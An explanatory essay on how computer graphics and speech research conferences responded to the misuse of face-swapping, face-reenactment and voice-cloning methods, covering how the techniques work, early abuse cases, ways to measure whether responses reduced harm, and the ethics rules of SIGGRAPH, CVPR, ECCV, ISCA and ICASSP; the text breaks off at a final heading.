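# How computer graphics and speech synthesis researchers responded to the misuse of their work

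## How faces and voices are synthesised, and how a slowdown in abuse could be measured

A deepfake is an image, video or recording, made or altered by machine learning, that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. The name comes from a Reddit user who posted face-swapped pornography in 2017, but the methods are older. They came from computer graphics researchers, who wanted to animate faces for films, games and dubbing, and from speech researchers, who wanted computers to read text aloud in voices people would be willing to listen to. Other people then used these methods to make sexual images of women without their consent, defraud companies and mislead voters.

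Graphics researchers meet at SIGGRAPH, the annual conference of the computer graphics group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), and their main journal is ACM Transactions on Graphics. A program that alters a face must first find and measure it, which is a problem in computer vision, the study of how machines interpret images, so graphics researchers often publish such work at vision conferences like CVPR. Speech researchers meet at Interspeech, which the International Speech Communication Association organises, and at ICASSP, the signal processing conference of the engineering society IEEE. The graphics and speech communities have separate committees and rules, but they began sharing ideas early. In *Video rewrite*, Bregler, Covell and Slaney (1997) described to a speech workshop a program that made filmed people mouth new sentences, and they showed it at SIGGRAPH the same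 year.

### Swapping a face

Face swapping puts one person's face into footage of somebody else while keeping the pose, expression and lighting of the footage. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the original deepfake method uses an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from the list. Training adjusts both networks to make the rebuilt picture as close as possible to the original.

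The face swap uses one encoder with two decoders. Suppose someone wants to put Anna's face into a video of Beth. The encoder trains on pictures of both women, while one decoder trains only on Anna and the other only on Beth. Because both decoders share the encoder, the numbers it produces come to represent what the two sets of pictures have in common, such as the tilt of a head or an open mouth, and each decoder adds the features of its own person. The user then feeds a frame of Beth, x_B, to the encoder E and passes the resulting numbers to Anna's decoder D_A. The output, D_A(E(x_B)), is Anna's face with Beth's expression.

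*AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We're All F**ked* (Samantha Cole, 2017) reported the Reddit user's own, plainer explanation. He took a few hundred pictures of a face, generated millions of distorted copies and trained the network to undo the distortion. When given a different person's face, the network treated it as another distorted copy and "corrected" it.

*DeepFaceLab* (Petrov, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes an open-source package that makes a fake video in three phases: extraction, training and conversion. In extraction, the software finds the face in every frame, marks points such as the corners of the eyes, and turns each face to a standard position. After the network is trained, conversion puts the generated face where the old one was, matches the skin colour, blends the edges and sharpens the result. The user supplies two videos, whose expressions need not match, and can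 run the software on a computer with 2 gigabytes of graphics memory. Petrov and colleagues released the code in 2018 and argued that the release helps detection research because detectors need good fakes to train on.

The user must train the original method again for every pair of people. Li and colleagues describe newer systems that don't require this. In one design, a face recognition network reduces a picture of the wanted person to a list of numbers that represents their identity, and the generator applies that identity to any footage. The material needed has therefore fallen from hundreds of pictures to a single source image.

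### Driving a face

Face reenactment leaves the identity alone and changes what the face does. A performer's expressions and mouth movements drive the face of a person in existing footage. Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues (2020), in *Face2Face*, a paper they first presented at CVPR in 2016, did this live, with a three-dimensional model of the face:

face shape = average face + (identity basis × α) + (expression basis × δ)

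Here α is a list of 80 numbers describing the build of the face, and δ is a list of 76 describing its expression. The program can estimate them separately because the build stays the same throughout a video while the expression changes. It estimates α for the person in the footage from six key frames, in about 20 seconds. Then, for each frame of both videos, it renders a synthetic face, compares it with the real picture and adjusts the numbers until they match. It measures how the performer's expression differs from neutral and applies the corresponding change to the other face. The inside of the mouth is hard to model, so the program searches the person's own footage for the best-fitting mouth and warps it into place. Finally, it redraws the face under the scene's lighting and lays it over the video.

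The program ran at about 28 frames a second on a desktop PC, and an ordinary webcam filmed the performer. The clips of the person to be animated came from YouTube, and those in the main results had 286 to 431 frames, or roughly 10 to 15 seconds at 30 frames a second. The program worked poorly with long hair, beards and hard shadows, and with clips in which the person hardly moved their mouth. Later neural systems can animate a still image instead of a clip. According to the review *Face Deepfakes* (2025), they encode the image together with a driving video, and a decoder applies the video's motion to the image.

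### Copying a voice

Voice cloning is the synthesis of speech that sounds like a particular person. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) distinguishes it from voice conversion, which alters a recording of one speaker so that another seems to be talking. Cloning starts from written text and a sample of the voice. Researchers call it zero-shot cloning when a few seconds of audio are enough and the model needs no further training on the speaker.

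*Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, January 2023) describes VALL-E, a Microsoft system that generates speech much as a chatbot generates text. An audio codec, a program that compresses sound, divides a recording into 75 frames a second and describes each frame with eight codes, each chosen from a list of 1,024. Ten seconds of speech become a table of 750 rows and eight columns. The model receives the sentence to be spoken, as a string of speech sounds x, and the codes of a three-second sample of the speaker, C̃. From these it produces a table C for the new speech, having been trained to maximise p(C | x, C̃), the probability of the table given both inputs. One network generates the first column frame by frame, which determines the timing and much of the speaker's identity. Another fills in the remaining seven columns with finer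 detail, and the codec turns the table back into sound.

A three-second sample is enough because the model was trained on so many other voices. Wang and colleagues used 60,000 hours of English from more than 7,000 speakers, while earlier systems had used at most about 600 hours. On one of two test sets, listeners rated the synthetic speech as natural as the real recordings. The synthetic speech also kept the sample's emotion and the room's echo.

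By November 2026, cloning a voice no longer required a large company's hardware. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) presents a zero-shot cloning model released with open weights, so anyone can download it and run it unsupervised. It works in real time on a laptop or smartphone. Its training corpus holds 6.1 million hours of speech, about a hundred times as many as VALL-E's. On real-world recordings in four languages, its clones resembled the speakers more closely than clones from the closed commercial systems tested alongside it.

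### From demonstration to abuse

The 1997 program, Video Rewrite, cut footage of a speaker into short clips of the mouth, labelled each clip with its sounds, and reordered the clips to fit a new soundtrack. Bregler and colleagues tried it on old film of John F. Kennedy, but there was too little footage. *Synthesizing Obama* (Suwajanakorn, Seitz and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, 2017) notes that the right run of three sounds was available only 6% of the time.

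Commercial voice copying arrived four years later and also worked by cutting and rejoining recordings. In July 2001 AT&T Labs began selling Natural Voices, a program priced in the thousands of dollars. To copy a particular voice, a customer had to have its owner record 10 to 40 hours of readings in a studio, according to The New York Times' *Software Is Called Capable of Copying Any Human Voice* (2001). That is at least 12,000 times as much audio as VALL-E needs. The newspaper raised the possibility of fake phone calls from people one knows, though scientists then thought the technology too weak for fraud. Juergen Schroeter, who led the AT&T speech team, later wrote that under some conditions listeners could not be sure whether they were hearing a live speaker.

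Face2Face followed in 2016. It was intended for dubbing and video conferencing, and its clips included Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin. The paper has no passage on misuse, though members of the group later built detectors. In July 2017 Suwajanakorn and colleagues published their Obama system in ACM Transactions on Graphics. They trained a network on 17 hours of the president's weekly addresses to predict the shape of his mouth from sound alone, without a performer. They then drew a matching mouth and chin and set them into other footage of Obama. The soundtrack was Obama's own voice, so the system did not make him say anything new, but a cloned voice could have supplied new words.

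The abuse began publicly a few months later. Timothy Anderson of Stanford University dates the Reddit forum for deepfake pornography to November 2, 2017. Cole's article of December 11 named five famous women whose faces the user had put into pornographic videos. By mid-January 2018, members of such forums had made an easy-to-use application, FakeApp, according to Vice's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women’s Bodies*.

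The pornography did not come directly from the graphics demonstrations. The Reddit user told Cole that he was a programmer, not a researcher, and that he had built on general open-source libraries, including Google's TensorFlow. He compared his algorithm to one by Nvidia researchers that turns summer scenes into winter ones. The Nvidia researchers declined to comment on this use of the idea. Nothing in his account suggests that he relied on the code of Face2Face or the Obama system, so withholding either would probably not have stopped him.

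Sexual abuse of the technology began with face swapping and now also involves image generators. Famous women were the first targets because pictures of them were plentiful, but Cole recognised in 2017 that selfies made ordinary people possible targets too. Fraud by impersonation relies mainly on voice cloning. In a 2019 case cited by Sun and colleagues, fraudsters imitated a chief executive's voice to get a British energy company to transfer $243,000. The political case in the same survey also used only a voice, an imitation of Joe Biden's in robocalls to American primary voters in 2024. Reenactment and lip synchronisation nevertheless seem the obvious tools for political deception, since researchers demonstrated them on politicians' faces.

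### Four measures of a slowdown

Researchers can respond to misuse by withholding a model, building a detector or changing a conference's rules. Four measures can help test whether the response slowed abuse.

The natural way to measure the effect of withholding a model is to count the months until an equivalent tool is public. FakeApp came out about two and a half months after the Reddit forum opened. Judging whether a tool is equivalent should take into account the quality of its output, how much material it needs from the victim, and how much skill the user needs. FakeApp mattered because it reduced the skill needed, since working code already existed. A delay helps only if people use the time, for instance to have a detector or a law ready when the tool comes out.

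The number of abusive items, or of tools for making them, is a more direct measure of the harm, but it is hard to establish because a count includes only what people looked for and could find. Reports can rise because of a newspaper article and fall because a forum has become private. Formal bans are a poor substitute for a count. Reddit, Twitter and other sites banned face-swapped videos soon after they appeared, but the videos often stayed up, according to Vice's *“Deepfake” videos like that Gal Gadot porn are only getting more convincing*.

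Success per attempt is the share of attempts that achieve their purpose, such as getting a payment released with a cloned voice. Listening experiments give a rough idea of it. In one that Sun and colleagues review, people recognised fake speech about 73% of the time. In another, people thought a clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly judged whether a voice was artificial only about 60% of the time. Participants are listening for fakes and a clerk on the telephone usually is not, so these figures probably understate the danger. The number of attempts must be measured too. If a bank's new check halves the success rate of fraudulent calls from 2% to 1%, but the number of those calls triples from 10,000 to 30,000, successful frauds still rise from 200 to 300.

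Displacement is the movement of abuse to another tool or site when one closes. If a site with 1,000 abusive videos a month shuts down and its rivals gain 800, the total falls by only 200 a month. Counting videos on the closed site alone would put the reduction at 1,000. Displacement is a serious worry for sexual imagery because the software runs on home computers and videos can be uploaded anywhere.

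### How good is a detector?

Detectors are meant to make each attempt at abuse less likely to succeed. Researchers describe their accuracy by the share of fakes they miss and the share of genuine recordings they wrongly flag. A detector scores each recording, with higher scores for likelier fakes, and flags those above a threshold its operator chooses. Suppose five fakes score 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and five genuine recordings score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses one fake and wrongly flags one genuine recording, so both error rates are 20%. The equal error rate (EER) is the rate at the threshold where the two match, and a lower EER means a more accurate detector.

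The AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random genuine item, and it does not depend on a threshold. The ten recordings make 25 pairs of one fake and one genuine, and the fake scores higher in all but one, where it scores 0.4 and the genuine recording 0.6. The AUC is therefore 24/25, or 0.96, where 0.5 would be guessing and 1.0 perfect. Although this AUC sounds excellent, the same detector's EER on the same data is too high for any bank to accept.

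Neither number reflects how rare fakes are. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 calls, 100 of them fake, and runs a detector at an EER of 1%. It catches 99 of the fakes but also flags 999 honest customers, about ten false alarms for each fake caught. Both numbers also measure performance only on the test data, so they are a poor guide to how well the detector would catch fakes from a generator built after the test.

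### The missing comparison

Suppose a voice-cloning service records 500 abusive clips a month, starts checking that the owner of each voice consents to the cloning, and then records 400 a month. The check may have caused the drop, but abusers may also have lost interest or found a better tool, or people may have grown tired of reporting clips. Measuring the check's effect would require knowing how many clips there would have been without it, which nobody can observe.

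Researchers can estimate what would have happened without the check by looking at a similar service that lacks it. If the count fell from 500 to 400 on both services, the check probably did nothing. If it fell to 400 on the service with the check but rose to 700 on the other, the check may have prevented about 300 clips. Economists call this method difference in differences, because it takes the change where the measure applied and subtracts the change where it did not. A response can therefore succeed even while abuse rises, if abuse rises faster where the response was not applied.

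This comparison can still mislead if users move from one service to the other. Suppose the service with the check falls from 500 clips to 300, while the comparison service rises from 500 to 700 because users moved there. Subtracting one change from the other gives an apparent reduction of 400 clips, although the total is still 1,000. Whoever makes the comparison must therefore choose a service that departing users would not switch to, or count the total as well.

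Many of the steps researchers can take leave no comparison group. A conference rule applies to all of the conference's authors at once, and a developer who withholds a model withholds it from everyone. Comparisons are more likely to be possible for products and websites, where one company may add a safeguard months before its rivals, or one country may pass a law that its neighbour does not.

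## SIGGRAPH: workshops on truth in graphics, an abandoned code and an ethics clause

In August 2018, nine months after the Reddit forum for deepfake pornography opened, Chris Bregler, Irfan Essa and Hany Farid organised a SIGGRAPH workshop on truth in images, videos and graphics. Bregler, who worked at Google, had co-written Video Rewrite two decades earlier. Essa, of Georgia Tech, worked on computer vision and computational journalism. Farid specialised in digital forensics, the study of how to detect tampering in pictures and recordings.

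ACM SIGGRAPH held a workshop called *Truth in Images, Videos, and Graphics*. Its organisers wrote that graphics had achieved one of its goals, producing images that viewers cannot tell from camera footage, and that the same tools could distort the truth. They wanted the people who make media to "reflect on the responsibilities of both the technology creators and users". The invited speakers included Alexei Efros of Berkeley, Hao Li, who ran the avatar company Pinscreen, and Ira Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, one of the three researchers behind the Obama system.

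The programme used the Obama system as its example of a video in which a real person says something they never said, although the system had only matched Obama's mouth to his own recorded words. It also covered the detection of manipulated images and the staging of photographs. The organisers' example of staging was *The Valley of the Shadow of Death*, a famous photograph of the Crimean War whose photographer probably arranged the scene. A staged photograph contains no altered pixels, so a manipulation detector would not flag it.

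The organisers were worried about journalism and about what viewers could be led to believe. Their announcement does not mention sexual imagery, then the best-known abuse of face swapping. A pornographic deepfake can humiliate the woman in it even when every viewer knows it is fake, so better detection would help her much less than it would help a newspaper deciding whether to trust a video.

The next workshop came closer to that problem. Li organised it for SIGGRAPH Asia, the conference's sister event, on November 17, 2019. According to SIGGRAPH Asia's *Truth in Graphics and the Future of AI-Generated Content*, one of the 13 speakers was Noelle Martin, an Australian whom anonymous abusers had targeted for about seven years. They started by doctoring pictures of her into pornography, well before deepfakes existed. Martin had campaigned to make sharing intimate images without consent a crime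 across Australia, but her abusers went on to distribute fake pornographic videos of her.

Several of the other speakers made the tools. One was an engineer on ZAO, a face-swapping app, and another managed the development of Snapchat's image-altering lenses. Alexandre de Brébisson had co-founded Lyrebird, which let anyone copy their own voice for free from a few minutes of audio. Bregler, still at Google, now worked on synthetic media and on limiting its abuse. One of the workshop's stated aims was to find out how researchers could prevent others from misusing their techniques. The workshop also covered algorithmic bias, such as computer-judged beauty contests that gave lower scores to people with dark skin, which left less time for deepfakes.

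Neither workshop set out to produce a rule or a standard. *Truth in Graphics and Future of AI-Generated Content* (Li, Martin and colleagues, 2019), an abstract in SIGGRAPH's history archive, describes the 2019 workshop's aims but makes no recommendations. The workshop was part of a series called Frontiers, which SIGGRAPH started because conference income had pushed its reserves about $2 million above the level its policy called for, according to ACM SIGGRAPH's *Chair's Corner*. The pandemic then cost the organisation about $850,000 in one year, and it budgeted for a further loss of $675,000 the next.

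The subject nevertheless remained on the programme. Computer Graphics World reported in *SIGGRAPH Offers Glimpse at Speakers for Its Virtual Conference* (2021) that Farid was a featured speaker at that year's conference. A Frontiers workshop two years later emphasised persuading people to trust technology, which is a different task from stopping others from abusing it. In *Building Trust With Computer Graphics and AI*, Henchoz, Groves and colleagues (2023) described trust as necessary for AI products in media, health and environmental technology to succeed.

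### Bargteil's essay

Adam Bargteil, who chaired SIGGRAPH for a year, wrote the fullest account of how its leaders saw the matter, a short essay called *On Ethics* (ACM SIGGRAPH, 2021). He published it on June 7, 2021, and it also appeared in the organisation's June newsletter (ACM SIGGRAPH, 2021). Bargteil disliked the word "ethics" because people used it for everything from plagiarism to hostile workplaces. He sorted the complaints he received into three groups: publications, harassment and discrimination, and the negative impacts of research.

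Bargteil could describe working procedures for publications and harassment. ACM, SIGGRAPH's parent organisation, hires investigators and lawyers and sets up volunteer committees, which he compared to juries. A committee can bar an offender from ACM activities for some years. He had much less to report on negative impacts. The community had largely left that discussion to the press, which he thought was "probably a mistake", and he had heard of journalists ambushing researchers or quoting them out of context. SIGGRAPH had run a few workshops. Some people had tried to codify the acceptable uses of image and video manipulation, but this proved too difficult. Others had suggested a section on ethics in papers or on review forms, but that idea had "not yet gained traction".

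Bargteil did not explain who had attempted the code or where they got stuck, but the difficulty is easy to reconstruct. A list of acceptable uses needs a test, and the obvious one is whether the person shown has consented. That test would allow dubbing an actor with the actor's permission and forbid pornography made without permission. It would presumably also forbid the work of Barnaby Francis, an artist who works as Bill Posters and was one of the speakers in 2019. He had recently made deepfakes of Mark Zuckerberg and other celebrities, which spread on Instagram and raised awkward questions about Facebook's rules on propaganda. An exception for satire would allow his deepfakes, but it would also protect anyone who passed off a smear as a joke, and somebody would have to judge the maker's intentions.

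Enforcing the code would have been even harder. It could have influenced what researchers built and released, but it addressed how people used the results, and most of those people had no connection with SIGGRAPH. The Reddit user who made deepfake pornography famous, for example, was not a researcher, so a ban from ACM conferences would not have affected him.

The essay did not lead to a new initiative during Bargteil's term. In his farewell message, published later in 2021, he listed three major initiatives: online events, online communities and a better approach to membership. He also regretted that a one-year term left a chair little time to settle in. The short term may help explain why nobody saw the code through, since it would have needed years of patient negotiation.

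### The Ethics clause

SIGGRAPH's *Technical Papers* call for 2022 covers plagiarism, double submission, anonymity and the lobbying of reviewers, but it still has no rule about harm and no passage on the ethics of the research itself. The submission policy in SIGGRAPH Asia's *Technical Papers* call for 2022 has no such passage either, although Bargteil directed that conference's new track for shorter papers.

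SIGGRAPH's *Technical Papers* call for 2023 includes a clause headed "Ethics". Submissions were due in late January of that year, more than five years after deepfake pornography became public. The 2026 call repeats the clause almost word for word.

Under the clause, authors should know and follow ACM's code of ethics, and if they experiment on people they should also follow ACM's policy on human participants. Suppose a team submits a method that makes a single photograph of a person speak. Reviewers who do not know the authors' names write four full reviews, and a committee of about 100 experts decides whether the paper is good enough, "solely based on its technical merits and novelty". If the committee rejects the paper, it gets no ethical evaluation, and its authors can submit it elsewhere. SIGGRAPH accepts roughly 20% to 30% of submissions, so 70 to 80 of every 100 such papers would be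 rejected without an ethical evaluation.

If the committee wants to accept a paper that raises an ethical issue, SIGGRAPH forwards it to "a relevant ACM body", which can recommend changes or, in extreme cases, rejection. The Technical Papers Chair makes the final decision, which is an unusual power for someone who otherwise organises the process and does not review papers. SIGGRAPH already accepts papers on condition that the authors make certain changes, and a committee member checks those changes. A change that ACM recommended on ethical grounds could go through the same check.

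The clause does not define an ethical issue, name the ACM body, or assign anyone to look for problems. So a committee member has to notice the danger in a paper while following an instruction to judge only its technical quality.

SIGGRAPH's rules on copyright are firmer. Authors must have permission from the owner of any picture or video they use, or explain why they went without it. SIGGRAPH's *Technical Papers Frequently Asked Questions* for 2026 gives nine examples of reasons for rejecting a paper without review. They include missing copyright permission, plagiarism, advertising and invented citations, but not the likely misuse of a method. The owner of a clip is often not the person in it, so a research team could meet the copyright rule by licensing an interview from a television company, even if the interviewee objected to having their face reanimated.

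Even rejecting a paper would do little to keep a dangerous method from the public. SIGGRAPH lets authors post their papers in online archives during review, so anyone may be able to read a method before an ethics body has seen it. Withholding the code is easier. SIGGRAPH encourages authors to submit code but tells reviewers not to penalise those who don't, so a team that withholds its code for safety should lose nothing in review. However, the paper must contain enough information for readers to recreate the program. There are good scientific reasons for this requirement, but it means that withholding code delays others only for as long as a competent programmer needs to rewrite it.

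Outsiders cannot easily tell how often SIGGRAPH has used the clause. The clause does not provide for a public record of referrals, and neither the 2023 nor the 2026 version gives an example of a referral. Bargteil wrote in 2021 that ACM worked hard to keep allegations and sanctions confidential, and it may well treat referred papers the same way. He mentioned "a few test cases", but these concerned inappropriate content in papers. His example of such content was the Lena image, which he would once have used without a second thought but would no longer use.

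### What computer vision conferences ask

The computer vision conference CVPR also publishes face synthesis research. In November 2021, five months after Bargteil's essay, CVPR (2021) told reviewers for its 2022 conference to check whether a paper discussed its possible negative effects on society. A meaningful discussion was to count in the paper's favour, but reviewers could not reject a paper solely because it had none. The organisers admitted that their community had paid less attention to the issue than other AI communities, and wrote that they wanted to raise awareness "without introducing a formal policy (yet)".

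CVPR also published ethics guidelines for the 2022 conference, adapted from those of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The guidelines list possible harms, including several that deepfakes and cloned voices cause: theft, fraud, harassment, and the impersonation of public figures to influence politics. Reviewers could flag glaring violations to an ombudsperson outside the ordinary review, who would advise the program chairs. The chairs could reject the paper in rare cases. The examples of a violation were clearly offensive content and research on people's data without an ethics board's approval. Both concern how researchers conduct and present their work, so a team could avoid both and still publish a tool that is effective for fraud.

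The guidelines also cover research whose purpose is questionable. If the questionable application is incidental, researchers can demonstrate their method on something harmless. For instance, they can use a general image classifier to sort pictures of birds instead of sorting people by ethnicity. If the method and the application are inseparable, as in a program that reconstructs a person's face from their speech, researchers have to ask whether the scientific value outweighs the harm. Face reenactment lies between these cases. Researchers could film consenting volunteers instead of downloading clips of presidents, which would make the demonstration less provocative, but the program would work just as well on presidents.

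Four years later, CVPR's position had hardly changed. Its 2026 reviewer guidelines contain nearly the same passage on societal impact, with the word "yet" still in brackets. Under these guidelines, an author who ignores an obvious danger in their own work risks, at most, missing out on some credit, whereas a reviewer who hands in a review late risks the rejection of every paper on which they are an author.

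The European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) goes somewhat further. For 2026, it lets reviewers flag papers that raise significant ethical concerns and sends these to an ethics committee. The committee advises the program chairs, who can reject a paper with grave problems but expect to do so only in exceptional circumstances. ECCV also says authors should discuss any harm that could be significant, or that reviewers might consider significant. They should consider possible remedies and everyone who could be affected, especially vulnerable groups. ECCV's suggestions include releasing a model only to approved users, publishing a defence alongside an attack, and monitoring for misuse.

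### Should reviewers weigh harm?

SIGGRAPH's separation of ethics from merit has advantages. A specialist in rendering can judge whether an image has the right shadows but may know nothing about bank fraud or sexual abuse. ACM can call on lawyers, investigators and standing committees, which Bargteil thought SIGGRAPH could never provide for itself. If every reviewer weighed harm, whether a paper was accepted would also depend more on who reviewed it, since people disagree about how much risk to tolerate. A reviewer who disliked a rival's work could present that dislike as a moral objection. As the CVPR and ECCV guidelines both point out, real-world effects often come from the combined progress of many papers, so rejecting the latest could punish its authors for a danger that dozens of others had helped create.

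Judging papers on technical merit can reward work that is useful to abusers, because novelty in this field often means needing less material from the person copied or producing a more convincing result. Suppose two teams present equally good methods for animating a photograph, and one adds a standard watermark, a hidden signal by which a program can later recognise the output. The watermark earns that team nothing under SIGGRAPH's clause because it adds no technical novelty. The page limit also discourages authors from discussing misuse. Those who want the committee to consider their paper for the shorter track have seven pages, not counting references and up to two pages of figures, so a paragraph on misuse takes the place of one that reviewers will mark.

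The clause also takes effect late. ACM sees the paper after the researchers have built the system and the committee has judged the paper worth publishing. An objection then can change the wording or perhaps the release of the code, but not the choice of project. Researchers who know from the start that reviewers will ask about harm have a reason to think about it while they can still design a safeguard.

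Technical reviewers are often the people best able to recognise a danger, because they understand what a method makes possible, but they are less well placed to decide what should happen next. ECCV's procedure therefore makes better use of them than SIGGRAPH's does, since reviewers raise concerns and a separate committee assesses them. SIGGRAPH could add a question about misuse to its review form and leave the rest of its procedure unchanged, including how it decides on merit. This is close to the suggestion that Bargteil reported in 2021.

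Requiring authors to write about harm would not determine what they say about it. Without such a requirement, the Face2Face team wrote nothing about misuse, while Petrov and colleagues discussed it to defend releasing DeepFaceLab. An ethics statement can justify releasing a tool as easily as withholding it, and a CVPR reviewer could reasonably give credit for either.

### Have the rules reduced abuse?

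No published evidence links the rules of SIGGRAPH, CVPR or ECCV to a fall in abuse. The conferences' own documents set no target, and they don't report how many abusive videos there were or how many authors changed a paper or held back code because of a rule.

CVPR introduced its check for 2022, when SIGGRAPH had no ethics clause, so comparing the two conferences could help test whether the rules changed what authors do. Someone could compare the share of face-synthesis papers that discussed misuse at each conference in 2021 and 2022. If the share rose from 10% to 50% at CVPR and from 10% to 20% at SIGGRAPH, the check might account for 30 of the 40 percentage points gained at CVPR. The same comparison could cover the share of teams that released their code, which matters more to an abuser than whether a paper discusses misuse.

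For the rule to reduce abuse, it would also have to stop or delay the release of a usable tool, and abusers would have to lack a good substitute. The early history of face swapping gives little reason to expect either. The Reddit user's program relied on libraries that no graphics conference had reviewed as a face-swapping tool. DeepFaceLab's code had been public for two years when Petrov and colleagues described it in a paper, so even a strict conference would have acted too late to delay its release.

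## Speech conferences: ethics codes and what authors write about misuse

The International Speech Communication Association (ISCA), which organises Interspeech, has had an ethics code for authors since August 2019, about three years before SIGGRAPH introduced its ethics clause. The January 2024 version of ISCA's *Code of Ethics for Authors* has five points. Authors must not fabricate data, plagiarise, or use pictures and other content without the copyright owner's permission. Their work must not include "inappropriate content in terms of human rights". All authors must take responsibility for the paper, and they cannot list an AI tool as a co-author.

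None of ISCA's five points covers what other people might do with a published method. The point on human rights comes closest, but the evidence ISCA may request for it is an ethics committee's approval or the consent of the people involved in the research. As with CVPR's guidelines, a team could comply fully and still publish a tool that works well for fraud. ISCA says its checks are not limited to the five points, so its ethics committee could look into a complaint about a dangerous method, but it would have no written standard for judging one.

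ISCA also encourages authors to make their code and data freely available. This is good advice for most speech research because it lets others check the results, but in voice cloning research it encourages authors to release the cloning tool itself. Authors who withhold a model for safety reasons break no rule, though they go against ISCA's stated preference.

The code has changed little since ISCA published the first version for Interspeech 2019. That version had the same five points and the same encouragement to share code, which is missing from the text posted for the 2021 conference but returns in the text for 2022. By 2024 ISCA had added the rule on AI co-authors and a harsher penalty, under which it can also remove an offender's other papers from the same conference. The DiSS 2025 workshop's *Code of Ethics* reprints the January 2024 text unchanged, and the Interspeech template for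 2027 quotes its rule on AI tools. ISCA revised the code in February 2023, a month after Microsoft researchers described the voice-cloning model VALL-E, but it has never added a rule about cloned voices.

The checklist for authors submitting to Interspeech 2026 also has no question about misuse. It covers whether they describe the limitations of their work, whether newly collected data needed ethics approval, and whether the code is public or the paper detailed enough for others to reproduce the work. Space is short, as at SIGGRAPH. A regular paper has four pages for its content, plus two reserved for acknowledgments, references and disclosures about generative AI. The 2027 template makes the AI disclosure compulsory, even for help with the writing.

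Reviewers can do little to fill the gap. ISCA's *Code of Conduct for Reviewers and Meta-Reviewers* forbids them to consider factors irrelevant to the review criteria, and reviewers who break the code can be excluded from future conferences. A reviewer worried about a voice-cloning paper would have to guess whether misuse counted as relevant.

ICASSP, the other large speech conference, does require a passage on ethics. Under its *Conference Policies* for 2027, every paper needs a section headed "Compliance with Ethical Standards", even if the study needed no ethical approval. However, the rule concerns experiments on people and animals, and ICASSP supplies model sentences, including one stating that the study used open data and that the data's licence confirms it needed no approval. A voice-cloning paper could meet the requirement by adapting that sentence, without discussing misuse.

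### Misuse of data

ISCA does address misuse in its *Code of Conduct for Challenge, Special Session, Tutorial and Workshop Organisers*, which tells organisers to make sure that speakers gave informed consent, to anonymise recordings, and to have data users accept terms covering privacy, ethics and "non-misuse of the data". Organisers who break the code can lose their session or their right to run another. One challenge at Interspeech 2026 made teams sign an agreement before they received anything, according to its *Rules & Ethics* page. The challenge used data governed by the privacy policies of the hospital group Mass General Brigham.

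So ISCA already accepts that speech researchers should sometimes restrict access to what they share, but it applies this to recordings and not to models. That protects the people in a dataset better than everyone else. Victims of cloned-voice fraud have usually never taken part in a speech experiment, and ISCA's terms of use don't cover the few seconds of their voice or the good model that an impostor needs.

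### Barnett's count

Authors may write about misuse even if the conferences do not ask about it. *The Ethical Implications of Generative Audio Models* (Barnett, 2023) measured how often they did. Barnett searched the ACM's database and a large preprint archive and found 884 papers from February 2018 to February 2023 that contained the terms "generative model" and "audio". After removing duplicates and papers that did not present or study a model for generating sound, Barnett read the remaining 171 in full, including their appendices.

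Only 16 of the papers, or 9%, discussed any negative effect on society, while 112, or 65%, mentioned a positive one. Six of the 16 had a short section on ethics or broader impact, and two of those sections were on the last page of an appendix. Apart from one paper entirely about energy consumption, the rest had at most three sentences on the subject.

| Year | Papers read | Discussing a negative effect |
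|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 15 | 0 |
| 2019 | 34 | 1 |
| 2020 | 35 | 5 |
| 2021 | 41 | 4 |
| 2022 | 42 | 4 |
| January 2023 | 4 | 2 |

Only two of the 32 papers on turning text into speech, the technique behind voice cloning, discussed a harm. That is a smaller share than the 9% for all 171 papers, which include work with little obvious potential for abuse, such as removing noise from recordings. Interspeech supplied 24 of the 171 papers, more than any other venue, but none of the 16 that discussed a harm. The overall rate would predict about two, so the zero could be due to chance.

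Barnett classified the papers alone, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have disagreed. The search also missed speech papers that never use the term "generative model". The count predates much of the abuse, because it ended just before March 2023. *Not My Voice!* (2024) reports that voice-related reports in the OECD's database of AI incidents began to rise sharply that month.

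### Newer statements

No comparable count of speech papers from 2024 to 2026 appears to exist, and the nearest one covers music. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined two conferences with opposite rules. ISMIR, a conference on music information retrieval, offered authors an optional extra page for ethics in 2024, and 37 of 133 papers used it. Eight of the 37 statements only reported an ethics board's approval, described the data or said that the authors saw no problem. Five of the other 29 mentioned voice imitation.

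NIME, a conference on new musical instruments, requires an ethics statement, and 49 of the 50 papers on machine learning from 2024 and 2025 had one. Most were a single paragraph on funding, recruitment and consent, because NIME's instructions listed those subjects. Requiring a statement therefore gets nearly everyone to write something, but what they write depends largely on how the instructions are worded. ICASSP's compulsory section resembles NIME's, so it would probably lead to the same kind of paragraph.

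The machine learning conference NeurIPS rightly asks authors about the harm their work could do, but it has received thin answers. It made a statement on broader impact compulsory in 2020 and later reduced it to an item on a checklist. The item gives disinformation and fake profiles as examples of harm and suggests remedies such as restricting access to a model. *SENSE* (2026), a paper on synthesising speech from brain activity, includes the completed checklist. The justification given for this item is "Broader impact is discussed", with no indication of where.

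Several recent papers on cloned speech discuss misuse, although a handful of examples can't show how common such discussion is. *One Voice, Many Tongues* (2026), which clones scientists' voices to present their talks in other languages, warns of identity theft and misinformation. It recommends watermarks and voice authentication for public applications, but leaves it to the developers of those applications to add them. *A Lightweight Pipeline for Noisy Speech Voice Cloning and Accurate Lip Sync* (2025) is franker, acknowledging that its own system has no watermark and no means of detection.

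Other teams describe limits they set on their own work. *Building and Evaluating a Synthetic Bengali Speech Resource for Telecom Customer Care* (2026) reports cloning one woman's voice with her permission. *Data Augmentation for L2 English Speaking Assessment using TTS* (2026) describes cloning the speech of people learning English and using the results only to train systems that grade speaking tests. These statements are more informative than a general warning about deepfakes because a reader can check what the researchers did.

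### VoiceCraft: releasing the model to help defenders

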